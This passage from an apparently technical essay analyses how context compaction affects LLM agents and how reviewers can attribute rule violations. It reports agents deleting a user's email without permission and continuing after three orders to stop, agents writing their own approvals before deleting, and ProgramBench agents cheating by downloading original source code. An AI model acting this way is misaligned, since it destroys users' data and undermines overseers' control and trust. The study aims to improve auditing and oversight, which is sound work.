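Clearing tool results lowered scores only a little, as one would expect if agents can repeat the calls. Removing old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by 16 points, which fits the idea that an agent can't look up its reasons again, but it didn't lower the other two models' scores. Perhaps some models repeat more of their reasoning in ordinary messages, which the summarizer still receives, though the experiment didn't test this. On ProgramBench, no method made a significant difference.

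Saving the old context to a file didn't beat an ordinary summary for any model. The scores alone don't show whether the agents never opened the file or opened it and gained nothing.

The results with Haiku suggest that summary quality matters for some agents. *CompactionRL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from coding tasks in which only the model writing the summaries changed.

### Do files make benchmarks forgiving?

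Salle and colleagues argue that the scores stay flat because current benchmarks are "compaction-friendly", and they don't conclude that compaction is harmless. The goal is fixed at the start, no user adds to it, and the agent's work accumulates on disk. After a compaction, the agent can open its own files and recover most of what it needs. On this view, we can infer little from the scores about work where most of the evidence can't be recovered.

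ProgramBench fits the argument, since nearly all of the agent's progress there is in files and even GPT-5.3-Codex did equally well at every threshold. PaperBench fits less well, because the agent also keeps its work in files, yet GPT-5.3-Codex lost over a third of its score at the lowest threshold. Keeping work in files may therefore be enough for only some models.

Salle and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that tested a GPT-5 agent with context compaction. The agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where an answer depends on almost every line of the input. The gap shows that summaries can fail badly when a task needs nearly all the details. It doesn't isolate the effect of files, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

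A comparison with uncompacted runs gives a better idea of what recovery costs. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tested agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for messages, notes and the like. An agent can query the apps again after compaction, so much of the evidence is recoverable. GPT-5.6 Luna got these results:

| What the agent worked from | Tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Average steps per task |
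|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 84.1% | 69.8% | 12.1 |
| A summary and the latest step | 76.8% | 57.1% | 18.6 |
| Recent history only | 53.2% | 18.5% | 30.0 |

With summaries, the agent took about 50 percent more steps and solved fewer tasks. Many of the extra steps were probably repeated lookups. On easy tasks, summaries lowered the score by less than two points, so a benchmark made up of such tasks would barely show the loss. Compaction does not always hurt performance. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, another model, MiniMax-M3, solved 84.2 percent of tasks with summaries and 82.1 percent with the full history.

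These experiments compacted very short histories. Even the uncompacted AppWorld runs peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the loss may be larger or smaller for a coding agent that compacts at 160,000 tokens. But the experiments weaken the idea that evidence an agent can recover is as good as evidence in its context. A direct test of the argument would give agents the same task with and without access to their earlier files. Salle and colleagues call for tasks whose constraints an agent can't recover from disk.

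ProgramBench runs tests on the finished program, and the version of PaperBench that Salle and colleagues used grades code. Neither measures the accuracy of what agents tell their users, so an agent could get full marks on either while its final report misstated the log from call 20.

### How much detail a summary keeps

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) measured how summary length changes with the length of the history. The experiments used four open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one about Wikipedia articles and one about long conversations. Summaries averaged 981 tokens for a history of 2,048 tokens and 3,015 tokens for one of 98,304, so they fell from 48 percent of the history's length to 3 percent.

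Cim and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore instructions about length, but their figures for gpt-oss-120B are less clear-cut. On the Wikipedia questions, the model's summary of a 96,000-token history was 0.8 percent of the original length when asked for a concise summary and 4.2 percent when asked for a very detailed one. The detailed summary was about five times as long but still left out most of the text.

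What survives also varies by chance. The researchers had each model summarize the same history ten times with the same prompt. The standard deviation of the summary's length was 20 to 34 percent of the average for histories of 4,000 tokens and 43 to 172 percent for histories of 96,000 tokens. Summaries of the longer histories were also less alike in meaning. One summary might therefore include the test log while another summary of the same run omits it. For the same reason, someone who has the stored history but not the summary can't recover the summary by running the compactor again.

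Their remedy divides the history into blocks and has several copies of the model work in parallel. Each copy reads the history up to the end of its block and summarizes only that block, and the harness joins the results. Smaller blocks preserved more of the facts needed to answer questions, though most of this gain may come simply from keeping more text. With blocks of 2,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120B's joined summaries took up 28 to 51 percent of a 96,000-token history on the Wikipedia questions, or roughly 27,000 to 49,000 tokens. Summaries this long use a lot of context and would bring the next compaction closer.

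#### Facts and decisions over repeated compactions

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested whether a model can detect that a fact is missing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented drug measurements, had it compress the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, and asked for 20 of the measurements. The model answered 40 percent correctly, reported the information as missing for the other 60 percent, and gave no wrong answers.

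The 40 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the summary. If it held for the whole list, the summary would contain 800 measurements in 3,000 characters. That is fewer than four characters each, too few even for the name of a drug. The sample may have been lucky, or the invented data may have had a pattern that the summary could state briefly. The lack of wrong answers is also weak evidence, since 20 questions are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 14 percent.

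A second test followed 20 project decisions, which came up naturally in an 88-turn conversation, through repeated compaction. Some were stated with their reasons. In one, the team had set the retry limit to seven instead of the usual three because of what it found in testing after a failure. After one compaction, 91 percent of the decisions were intact, after two 62 percent, and after three 46 percent. Total compression rose from 9-fold to 31-fold over the same steps, so the test can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of shorter text.

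When Zahn and Chana asked the model for a missing measurement in one test, it replied that it didn't have it. In the other test, a project decision was missing, and the model used ordinary defaults and kept working with the same confidence. A direct question about a fact prompts the model to check whether it has that fact, but nothing in routine work prompts that check. An agent writing its report at call 90 is closer to the second situation, because no one has asked whether it still has the log.

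### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Summarizers have to choose what to keep without knowing what the agent will need. Slipstream, the system that Chen and colleagues built, gets around this by letting the agent continue from the full context while another copy of the model writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps without having read it. A judge, also a language model, then compares the two:

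1. It scores from 0 to 10 how well the plan in the summary matches what the agent went on to do.
2. It scores from 0 to 10 how many of the facts behind those steps are in the summary.
3. It averages the two scores and accepts the summary if the result is at least 7.
4. If the judge rejects the summary, the system repairs the specific problem before the agent switches to it.

Chen and colleagues tested Slipstream on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp, where agents search the web for answers that are hard to find. Slipstream raised the success rate in every setting, by 1.3 to 8.8 points. On the coding tasks, letting the agent continue without judging the summary brought almost no gain, so the improvement came from the check. The models had only 9 and 36 billion parameters, and compaction on the coding tasks began at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the gains may differ for the large models and late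 thresholds that Salle and colleagues studied.

About 90 percent of the compaction failures in these tests were omissions. In one case, an agent was looking for a first name that fit a set of clues. It had partly verified Tom and had not yet checked Declan or Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian. The agent investigated those two and never returned to Tom, the correct answer, so it got the task wrong.

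Most errors affected the agent's behavior quickly. On BrowseComp, 97 percent first showed in the next step. On SWE-bench Verified, 60 percent did so in the next step and 88 percent within three. The judge had about two steps to examine on BrowseComp and nearly four on SWE-bench, enough to catch most of the errors.

The omission of the log from call 20 is harder to catch. If compaction happens at call 60 and the agent next needs the log at call 90, the steps the judge reads may not mention it, so a summary that omits it could pass. A summary that scores 10 for the plan and 4 for the facts also passes, because its average is 7, even though the judge's instructions define a 4 as missing some key information.

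### Statements the summarizer adds

Besides the invented rules and approvals that Chu found, summaries can contain statements with no basis in the earlier context, which the agent treats as part of its past. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had identified an 18-inch-tall sideshow performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named him as Jeffrey Hudson. The agent then searched for Hudson and never returned to its original line of search. In a trace without the summary, the agent would seem to have abandoned its finding for no reason.

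Semenov and Dorofeev warn that compaction introduces such errors, though they don't measure how often. They say their own scheme avoids the problem because no model takes part in the cutting. But when the agent finishes an exploration, it writes a description of what it learned, and only this description remains after full removal. The description could still contain errors, although the agent writes it while the evidence is in its context.

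Min and Chen did measure the problem, using OpenClaw's summary prompt on 90 AppWorld tasks with three runs each. They call an entry in a summary unsupported if neither a tool's output nor the previous summary establishes it. A separate model judged 26,881 entries:

| Section of the summary | Unsupported entries |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
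| Open to-do items | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |
| All entries | 17.9% |

Most unsupported entries were still accurate. In one check, 90.6 percent of them were correct, compared with 92.2 percent of supported entries. The user's instruction stays in the context in these tests, so it doesn't count as a source, and an entry that faithfully restates it is classed as unsupported. The judge also errs toward calling entries unsupported. But an invented entry that gets into one summary counts as supported in the next.

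Min and Chen then excluded nine failed runs with faulty task data and traced the remaining 35 back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of these, the agent was acting on a specific entry in the summary. No tool output supported 22 of the entries, and tool output contradicted another 3. The most common problem, in 15 runs, was an entry that changed the task's meaning when restating it. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a plan to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

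Looking only at failures can exaggerate the harm, since agents may also follow unsupported entries in successful runs. In another AppWorld task, a user wanted a copy of the previous day's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no. The summary included a decision to leave out meditation, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to no. In the third run, the agent had the same entry but still got the task right.

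Removing the entries is a better test of cause. With Min and Chen's filter, which deletes unsupported entries before the agent continues, the agent succeeded in all three runs of the habit task. Across two benchmarks and two models, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The average success rate rose in three of the four combinations and fell by one point in the other.

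Chen and colleagues attribute most failures to omissions, but in Min and Chen's tests most failed runs followed something the summary had added. Compaction couldn't remove the task instruction in those tests because it stayed in the context throughout, but a conflicting plan in the summary could still mislead the agent. Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Plans without a source are common in these summaries, but outright contradictions of the user seem rare. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in the SWE-chat sessions they examined contradicted only 3 of 269 constraints.

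Some developers warn the agent about its summaries. According to Min and Chen, the open-source Hermes Agent puts a notice before each summary telling the model to treat it as background, not active instructions. Such a notice doesn't identify which entries in the summary have a source.

Min and Chen's filter checks for a source, but it can't be used unchanged in every harness. In OpenCode, for example, the summary replaces the user's own messages, so the filter could delete the rule about the billing folder as unsupported. The filter also can't detect a wrong conclusion drawn from real evidence. If the summarizer had read the log from call 20 and wrongly blamed the database for the invoice failures, the entry would have a source and could pass.

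## What a reviewer can infer about what the agent remembered

A reviewer who finds a broken rule in a trace usually reaches a verdict by an argument like this:

1. The user's instruction appears earlier in the trace.
2. Whatever appears earlier in the trace was in the context when the agent acted.
3. Whatever is in the context is available to the model when it chooses what to do.
4. Therefore, the agent knew the rule and broke it.

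The reviewer can confirm the first premise by reading the trace. The second and third are assumptions about the harness and the model. Both usually hold in a short chat, so the reviewer can easily assume, without noticing, that they also hold in a long run.

### Where the argument breaks

Compaction makes the second premise unreliable. In the billing example, the premise is true at call 50 and false at call 75, although the view looks much the same at both points. After a compaction boundary, a reviewer can no longer assume that the agent had the rule in its context, though the summary may restate it. To find out, the reviewer has to read what the harness put in the context after compaction.

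If the log doesn't contain that text, the reviewer can still say that the user gave a rule and the agent broke it. This finding covers the whole product, including the harness, so it doesn't establish that the model disobeyed, though it may be all that a user who has lost data cares about.

The third premise is doubtful in long runs even without compaction. The table gives gpt-oss-120b's compliance rates in the two-option ConPACT test by Wang and colleagues. The first two columns of figures are for the full history, and the last is for a compacted context followed by the constraint:

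| Histories | No constraint | Constraint at the start of the full history | Constraint restated just before the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 46.1% | 65.1% | 98.3% |
| OpenResearcher | 49.1% | 70.7% | 94.5% |
| WildChat | 51.2% | 59.2% | 93.6% |

Having the constraint in the context raised compliance on WildChat by only 8 points. A reviewer who found the constraint in the model's input would be right about the second premise, but would have little reason to think the constraint affected the model's choice.

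The same thing happened in the test with free responses and tool calls. Compliance was 73.4 percent with the constraint in the full history, 31.8 percent after compaction, and 99.7 percent with the constraint restated. About 26 of the 68 points between the highest and lowest rates were already missing before compaction.

When the third premise fails, the violation is still the model's failure, because the rule was in its input and its output broke the rule. But "knew the rule and broke it" suggests that the model considered the rule and overrode it. A reviewer needs further evidence for that, such as a mention of the rule in the agent's reasoning shortly before the action.

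### Crediting a claim to evidence

A reviewer using the same argument can give an agent too much credit, as with the test log from call 20. If compaction removed the log before the agent wrote its report, the second premise fails here too. The third can also fail, because an agent may have a log in its context and still write a stock phrase such as "these failures predate my changes".

This mistake is harder to notice than misplaced blame, because the claim is true and nobody has a reason to investigate it. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the invoice tests failed before the refactor can compare the agent's report with the log. But a reviewer deciding how far to trust the agent's next report needs to know where the claim came from. An agent that says the failures predate the refactor without having the log might say the same thing if its own changes had caused them.

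A reviewer can infer little about a claim's source from its accuracy. In Min and Chen's tests, summary entries with no support in the tool outputs were correct almost as often as supported ones.

*The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) is a user's account of playing out a thriller with Claude in a chat of more than 6,000 messages. After a compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 continued the scene but guessed at one earlier event and got it wrong. The user knew the story and noticed. If the guess had been right, anyone checking it against the full chat would have concluded that the model remembered the event.

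### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her email without permission. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Instead, the agent started running commands that moved messages to the trash. In a comment, it labeled one command the "nuclear option", which would trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list.

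In the screenshots Willison describes, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, then tells it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It kept going, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes.

Yue blamed compaction. The same workflow had worked well on her small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

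The agent gave a different account in the exchange printed in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Yue reminded it that she had asked it not to act until she approved, and asked whether it remembered. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It added that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan.

This reply is very weak evidence that the agent had the rule in its context while it was deleting. Yue's question restated the rule, so the agent could have produced the same apology from the question alone.

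An open question would have been more informative. When EshAlora asked Claude whether it could see anything from the past, Claude replied that it had only a brief summary and its own note files. Even an answer like this describes only the context at the time of the question, so a reviewer should check it against the log.

#### What compaction would leave unexplained

The loss of the original instruction wouldn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were new. The screenshots show when she sent them, but not when the harness passed them to the model. The harness may have held them until the current series of tool calls had finished, so the model wouldn't have had them while it was deleting. Or it may have delivered them immediately, in which case the model received three orders to stop and carried on.

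Yue's wording may also have mattered. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of the three messages in the screenshots was a plain "stop".

#### How far the evidence goes

Yue's diagnosis rests on her own account. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that the outlet couldn't independently verify what had happened to her inbox. Yue also expressed some doubt about the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to a suggestion that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She said she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but "maybe I missed something".

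At least four explanations fit the published facts:

- The summary omitted her instruction, as she believes.
- The summary kept the instruction, but the model didn't follow it.
- An instruction to be proactive remained in one of the agent's files and outweighed hers.
- The agent applied instructions from earlier work to the new inbox.

TechCrunch raises the last possibility in connection with the test inbox. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when Yue asked it to check this inbox too, which makes that possibility more plausible. A summary that described the archiving but omitted the limit on the new inbox would resemble the one in the a.py case, which extended a task from one file to all of them.

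A reviewer could narrow this down using OpenClaw's transcript, which stores the summary from each compaction. They could read the last summary before the first deletion and the messages after that summary, then check the instruction files for anything about being proactive. The published accounts are based on Yue's posts and screenshots instead.

Many reports nevertheless gave a definite cause. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agents had deleted the inbox while "ignoring instructions to pause and ask for confirmation first". An AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) attributes the deletions to the agent "ignoring a critical safety rule". The OECD says that its incident monitor doesn't represent its official views. Saying that the agent ignored the original instruction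 assumes that the instruction was still in the agent's context, although "ignoring" is a natural word for carrying on after three orders to stop.

TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an executive at the AI company Kore.ai, assumes the opposite. It claims that the agent had "simply forgotten the instruction", without mentioning that this was Yue's own diagnosis. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more carefully reports that Yue said the agent lost the instruction during compaction, which is as much as the public evidence supports.

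### Testing the explanation on an artificial inbox

Yue's report prompted Wang and colleagues to test whether compaction could produce this kind of failure. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and tools to list, read and delete messages. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The software did not block deletions, so this instruction was the only safeguard.

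The harness compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summarization prompt. A scripted user then sent one of five messages, such as "Keep going", none of which authorized deletions. In a second version, the first message after compaction also restated the rule.

| Stage or condition | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
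| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The rule survived in the summaries for 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries had lost the rule (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries had kept it (8 percent).

The sessions are not fully independent, because the researchers ran the agent up to compaction only 20 times, then continued each run with each of the five messages. The 25 sessions with the rule come from only 5 summaries, and the 75 without it come from 15. All 28 deletions could have come from as few as 6 of those 15 summaries. The rate of zero before compaction also comes from 20 separate runs, which is too few to rule out a true rate as high as 14 percent.

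The comparison between 37 and 8 percent has another weakness. Summaries that omit a rule may also differ from the others in ways that encourage deletion. In Wang and colleagues' example, the summary left out the rule and also redefined the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted 10 emails.

Restating the rule is a better test of cause, because both versions used the same summaries, mailbox and follow-up messages. With the rule restated, deletions occurred in 13 sessions instead of 30. The missing rule therefore seems to explain about 17 of the 30, while some other part of the compacted context or the model's behavior seems to explain the rest. For example, a summary that redefines the task could still mislead an agent that has just been reminded of the rule.

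The 13 remaining failures also show how a model can break a rule that is in its latest user message. In one session, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The request for confirmation suggests that the rule influenced the agent's output, so a reviewer could justifiably say that this agent had the rule and broke it.

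A reviewer who had only the full histories of the 30 sessions with deletions, and applied the usual argument to each, would wrongly conclude in 28 of them that the agent still had the rule. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it used a different mailbox and a scripted user, so it can't confirm what happened in her mailbox.

### When compaction is not the cause

A reviewer who knows about compaction can make the opposite mistake of blaming it for a violation it didn't cause. The clearest examples come from the ProgramBench runs, which had three rules against cheating.

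Salle and colleagues looked for the first violation in each run. A model judge that flagged a run for cheating also gave its evidence, such as a command that downloaded the original source code. The researchers found each piece of evidence in the log, took the earliest, and checked how many compactions had already happened. The table gives the number of runs for two of the programs:

| When the first violation came | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
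|---|---|---|---|
| Before any compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After compaction, with the rule in the latest summary | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After compaction, with the rule missing from the latest summary | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper's main text states that cheating began before the first compaction, but this table supports that only for Claude Opus 4.6. Its first violation typically came within about 30 steps, in runs of about 1,400 steps. The agent still had the original prompt then, so a later summary could not have caused the cheating to start. A reviewer who examined only a violation near the end of such a run might see that the preceding summary omitted the rule and wrongly conclude that the omission started the cheating.

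The missing rule could be a result of the cheating rather than its cause. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already doing something forbidden may be less likely to restate the rule in its summary.

For the two GPT models, most first violations came after a summary that had dropped the rule. This is not strong evidence that losing the rule caused them, because these models' summaries often dropped rules anyway. The researchers followed 60 runs that had no violation before the first compaction, and checked all three rules after each compaction. The latest summary lacked the rule being checked in 3,940 of 4,980 cases, or 79 percent. Of the 26 violations in those runs, 23 followed a summary without the relevant rule, but about 21 would be expected to do so even if losing a rule had no effect on behavior.

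#### How likely is it that the rule was missing?

When a reviewer finds a violation after compaction but can't read the summary, general rates give some idea of whether the agent had the rule. Let L be the share of relevant rules that compaction removes, a the violation rate for removed rules, and b the violation rate for rules that survive. The share of violations in which the rule was missing is then:

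La / (La + (1 − L)b)

In the inbox experiment, L is 0.75, a is 0.37 and b is 0.08, so the rule was missing in 93 percent of violations. In the SWE-chat sessions, summaries had omitted 24 of the 161 constraints that became relevant after compaction. Agents violated 7 of those 24 and 26 of the 137 that summaries had kept, so the constraint was missing in only 21 percent of violations.

The difference comes mainly from L, which was 75 percent in one setting and 15 percent in the other. A reviewer who applied the inbox result to ordinary coding sessions would blame compaction far too often. The 21 percent is rough because a model judged the SWE-chat violations, and some of them may be features the agent left incomplete.

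The type of rule may matter too. Agents violated 4 of the 7 process instructions that the summary omitted and 3 of the 19 that it kept. For scope exclusions, the type that includes the billing rule, they violated none of the 6 omitted and 1 of the 19 kept. These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but they don't support a general assumption that an agent will break an exclusion that its summary omitted.

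### Model judges

A model that reviews transcripts can make the same mistakes as a person, depending on what it receives. The judge that looked for cheating on ProgramBench received the original task prompt, a list of the submitted files and suspicious excerpts from the run, but not the agent's context at the time of each action. Those materials were enough for its task, which was to decide whether the agent copied the original program. They don't show whether the agent still had the rule against copying in its context, so a verdict that the agent "attempted to cheat" doesn't establish whether it remembered the rule.

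Salle and colleagues used a separate judge for that question. They gave it one summary at a time, along with the original prompt, and had it search the full text for each rule. They didn't tell it whether the run contained a violation, and they instructed it to disregard any rule-breaking that the summary described. This precaution is sensible for human reviewers too, because someone who already knows that the agent deleted the emails may read a vague sentence in the summary as a clear prohibition.

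Judges disagree even when the question is narrow and the text is short. The two models that judged the SWE-chat summaries gave different answers for 30 of the 269 constraints. In 22 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, the stricter judge, marked the constraint as dropped, while Claude Sonnet 5 marked it as preserved. Both had to quote the sentence supporting any "preserved" verdict, so a person could settle such a case by reading the quotation.

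### The model, the harness and the user

A single violation can involve failures by the model, the harness and the user, and a verdict should treat them separately.

The model disobeys when it breaks a rule that is in its context. In the inbox experiment, it did this in the 13 sessions where it made deletions after the researchers had restated the rule.

The harness is responsible when it removes a rule that still applies. This is true even when the same model writes the summary and performs the task, as often happens, because writing a poor summary is a different failure from disregarding a rule, and the harness's developer decided to make the rule depend on the summary. Losing the rule doesn't excuse everything the agent does afterward. In 47 of the 75 inbox sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing. A reviewer could reasonably criticize an agent's judgment for deleting hundreds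 of emails without asking, even if nobody had told it to ask, but should first check whether the summary had told it to delete them.

The user chooses where to put the rule. Tom's Hardware reports that several commenters faulted Yue for putting hers in the main chat, where it was "borderline guaranteed to be forgotten". They recommended OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file, whose contents survive compaction. The advice is sound, but "guaranteed" is too strong, since measured retention ranges from almost nothing to nearly everything. A memory file also protects a rule only if the harness reloads it after each compaction. Chen's tests didn't protect memory entries this way, and violations of rules stored in memory rose almost as much as violations of rules given by the user.

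How much to blame the user depends on what information the product gave her. Yue had used a test inbox for weeks without trouble. By her account, though, only her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, so the earlier success was no evidence about whether her rule would survive it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by making their inbox larger than the compaction threshold.

Like the file permission in the billing example, a permission check on the deletion tool would have helped whichever explanation is correct. So TechRadar's argument that a prompt is not an adequate control doesn't depend on whether the agent forgot.

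### Reaching a verdict

A reviewer can separate these failures with six checks:

1. **Find the first violation.** A later one may be more serious, but the agent's context at the first shows what it had when it started breaking the rule.
2. **Look for an earlier compaction.** If there was none, compaction didn't cause the first violation. Remember that some kinds, such as clearing on a provider's servers, may leave no mark in the trace.
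3. **Read the context of that call.** Search for the rule in any wording, for a later permission, and for a summary that changes the task. If possible, give this step to someone who doesn't know what the agent did next.
4. **If the rule was there, look for signs that the model used it.** It may have mentioned the rule or asked for approval. Without such a sign, say that the model didn't follow the rule, not that it decided to break it.
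5. **If the rule was missing, test whether that mattered.** Run the agent again from the same context, with and without the rule restated, in a copy of the environment where it can do no harm.
6. **Check where the user gave the rule.** Find out whether the harness was supposed to preserve text from that place, and whether a permission setting could have blocked the action.

The fifth check takes more than a few reruns, because agents without the rule deleted emails in just 37 percent of the inbox sessions. At that rate, five independent reruns would all finish without a deletion about 10 percent of the time, and ten reruns about 1 percent of the time.

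The verdict then depends on what the reviewer found in the context:

| Context at the first violation | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The rule, in its original words or a faithful paraphrase | The model didn't follow its input |
| A summary that weakened or reversed the rule | The summary misstated the rule, and the reviewer should judge the agent's action against that version |
| No trace of the rule | The agent acted without the rule, and a rerun can test whether this caused the violation |
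| Unknown, because the log doesn't show it | The agent broke the user's rule, but whether it still had the rule is undetermined |

On the published evidence, Yue's case belongs in the last row.

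## How to record a compaction event

A reviewer has to leave the verdict open when the log doesn't show what the agent had in its context. The harness could have saved that information, because it assembles the input for every call. How much it needs to save depends on which questions a reviewer should be able to answer:

| Reviewer's question | What the harness records |
|---|---|
| Did anything leave the context? | A boundary with the time, the trigger, and the token counts before and after |
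| Did the context of this call contain this item? | An identifier and a hash for each piece of the context |
| What replaced the old text? | The summary, with the prompt and model that produced it |
| What did the context lose? | Lists of identifiers and constraints before and after |

### Marking the boundary

Claude Code can export an event when a compaction finishes. According to Anthropic, the event includes the trigger (automatic or manual), the duration, approximate token counts before and after, whether the compaction succeeded, and an error message if it failed.

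In the billing example, this event would show that an automatic compaction reduced the context from about 160,000 tokens to 10,000, but not whether the summary restated the user's rule.

The record also needs the compaction's position among the model calls, such as "after call 60", because timestamps and event numbers can mislead. Claude Code numbers its events, but the count restarts when a new process resumes a session. Anthropic therefore advises sorting by timestamp and using the numbers only to order events that share one.

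The record of a compaction should give both the last message the summarizer read and the first model call that included the summary. These can be several steps apart, because Claude Code sometimes prepares a summary in the background before the context window fills, and the agent may keep working in the meantime. Without both positions, a reviewer might blame the summarizer for omitting an instruction that arrived after it had read the history.

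Truncation and clearing need a boundary too, with a field for the kind of compaction.

### Listing what each call contained

The simplest way to show what was in the context is to save the full input of every call, but this stores the history again each time. Suppose an agent makes 400 calls and each adds 500 tokens. The first call sends 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the last 200,000. The total is:

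500 × (1 + 2 + … + 400) = 500 × 80,200 = 40,100,000 tokens

The history has 200,000 tokens, so the log is about 200 times as long. At four bytes per token, the log takes up 160 MB and the history 0.8 MB. Compaction doesn't solve the problem. If the harness cut the context to 10,000 tokens after call 320, the log would still contain about 28 million tokens.

A harness can avoid this repetition by dividing the context into segments, such as messages and tool results, and storing the text of each segment once. It gives each segment an identifier and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character changes. The record of a call then lists the segments in order, without their text.

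Even these lists can take up more space than the history. With one new segment per call, complete lists for all 400 calls would have 80,200 entries. If each entry is a 32-byte SHA-256 hash, the lists would take up about 2.6 MB. The harness can save most of this space by writing a complete list only at the start and after each compaction. For every other call, it records only the new segments and a reference to the previous list.

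| What the harness stores for 400 calls | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The full input of every call | 160 MB |
| The history once, and a complete list of hashes for every call | 3.4 MB |
| The history once, and only the changes for each call | 1 MB |

The last figure is based on about 500 bytes per call record. To reconstruct a call's input, a reviewer takes the last complete list before the call, applies the changes recorded since then, and fetches the text of each segment. If the harness also saved a hash of the whole input, the reviewer can check that the reconstruction is exact.

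Segment hashes should cover the text but not technical markers. Otherwise, Claude Code's moving cache marker would make old messages appear to change. If the harness shortens a tool result, the shortened version should be a new segment linked to the original, so the reviewer can tell which version the model received.

#### When the request isn't the whole input

These hashes cover the input as the harness sent it. If the provider clears or compacts that input on arrival, the harness also has to record the details of the change included in the response.

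A server can also keep state that doesn't appear in any request. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment by Zhang and Yang (2026) on the KV cache, where a server keeps intermediate results from text it has already processed. The harness removed some steps of a run from the request, but the server kept the cache from those steps, and this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

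The experiment involved abandoned steps, not compaction. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem to occur mainly when a server keeps a session's state after the harness discards steps, and less with ordinary caches that match the exact text of a prompt. For sessions at risk, they propose recording the cache's identifier, or a flag if the provider doesn't reveal the identifier.

### Keeping the summary and its origin

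The harness should save the exact summary, because running the summarizer again can produce a different one. It should also save the summarizer's model name and the full prompt it received. If the summary leaves out a constraint, a reviewer can then check whether the prompt said to keep constraints.

Recording the default prompt isn't a reliable substitute for recording the prompt the harness sent. In Claude Code, developers can attach a hook, such as a script that runs automatically at a certain point. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that text a hook prints before compaction becomes part of the instructions for the summary. The summarizer can therefore receive different instructions in two sessions that use the same version of Claude Code.

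The record should also show which segments the summary came from. A web page and a user's message may both contribute to it, but only the user has the authority to give instructions. Shah and Kathrotia attach a trust label to each segment and carry the labels through compaction. If a summary takes the lowest label among its sources, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. To avoid this, they suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted turns separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

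#### Summaries the harness can't read

When a provider encrypts the summary, other parts of the response may still be readable. An example response from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to model providers, includes two user messages in plain text and token counts of 1,240 for input and 310 for output.

A harness can record the two messages, the counts and a hash of the encrypted item, and list the item in the context of each later call. That would be enough to answer the first two questions for everything in plain text. If a constraint appears only in older text, the harness should record it as "undetermined" instead of "lost".

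The harness could also send the compacted context in a separate call, ask which of the user's instructions still apply, and save the answer. This wouldn't change the agent's own context, so the question couldn't remind the agent of a rule. The answer would be useful evidence, but a model can omit an instruction that is in its context or invent one that isn't.

### Listing what the context lost

Shah and Kathrotia separate exact checks from model-based ones. An exact check collects identifiers, such as file paths and ticket numbers, from the old context and searches for the same strings in the new one. It is fast and returns the same result every time.

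In the billing example, the summary omits the folder, so an exact check would report its name as missing. But 160,000 tokens of coding work may contain hundreds of file names, and the agent can safely lose most of them. A harness could put names from the user's messages at the top of the list of missing names.

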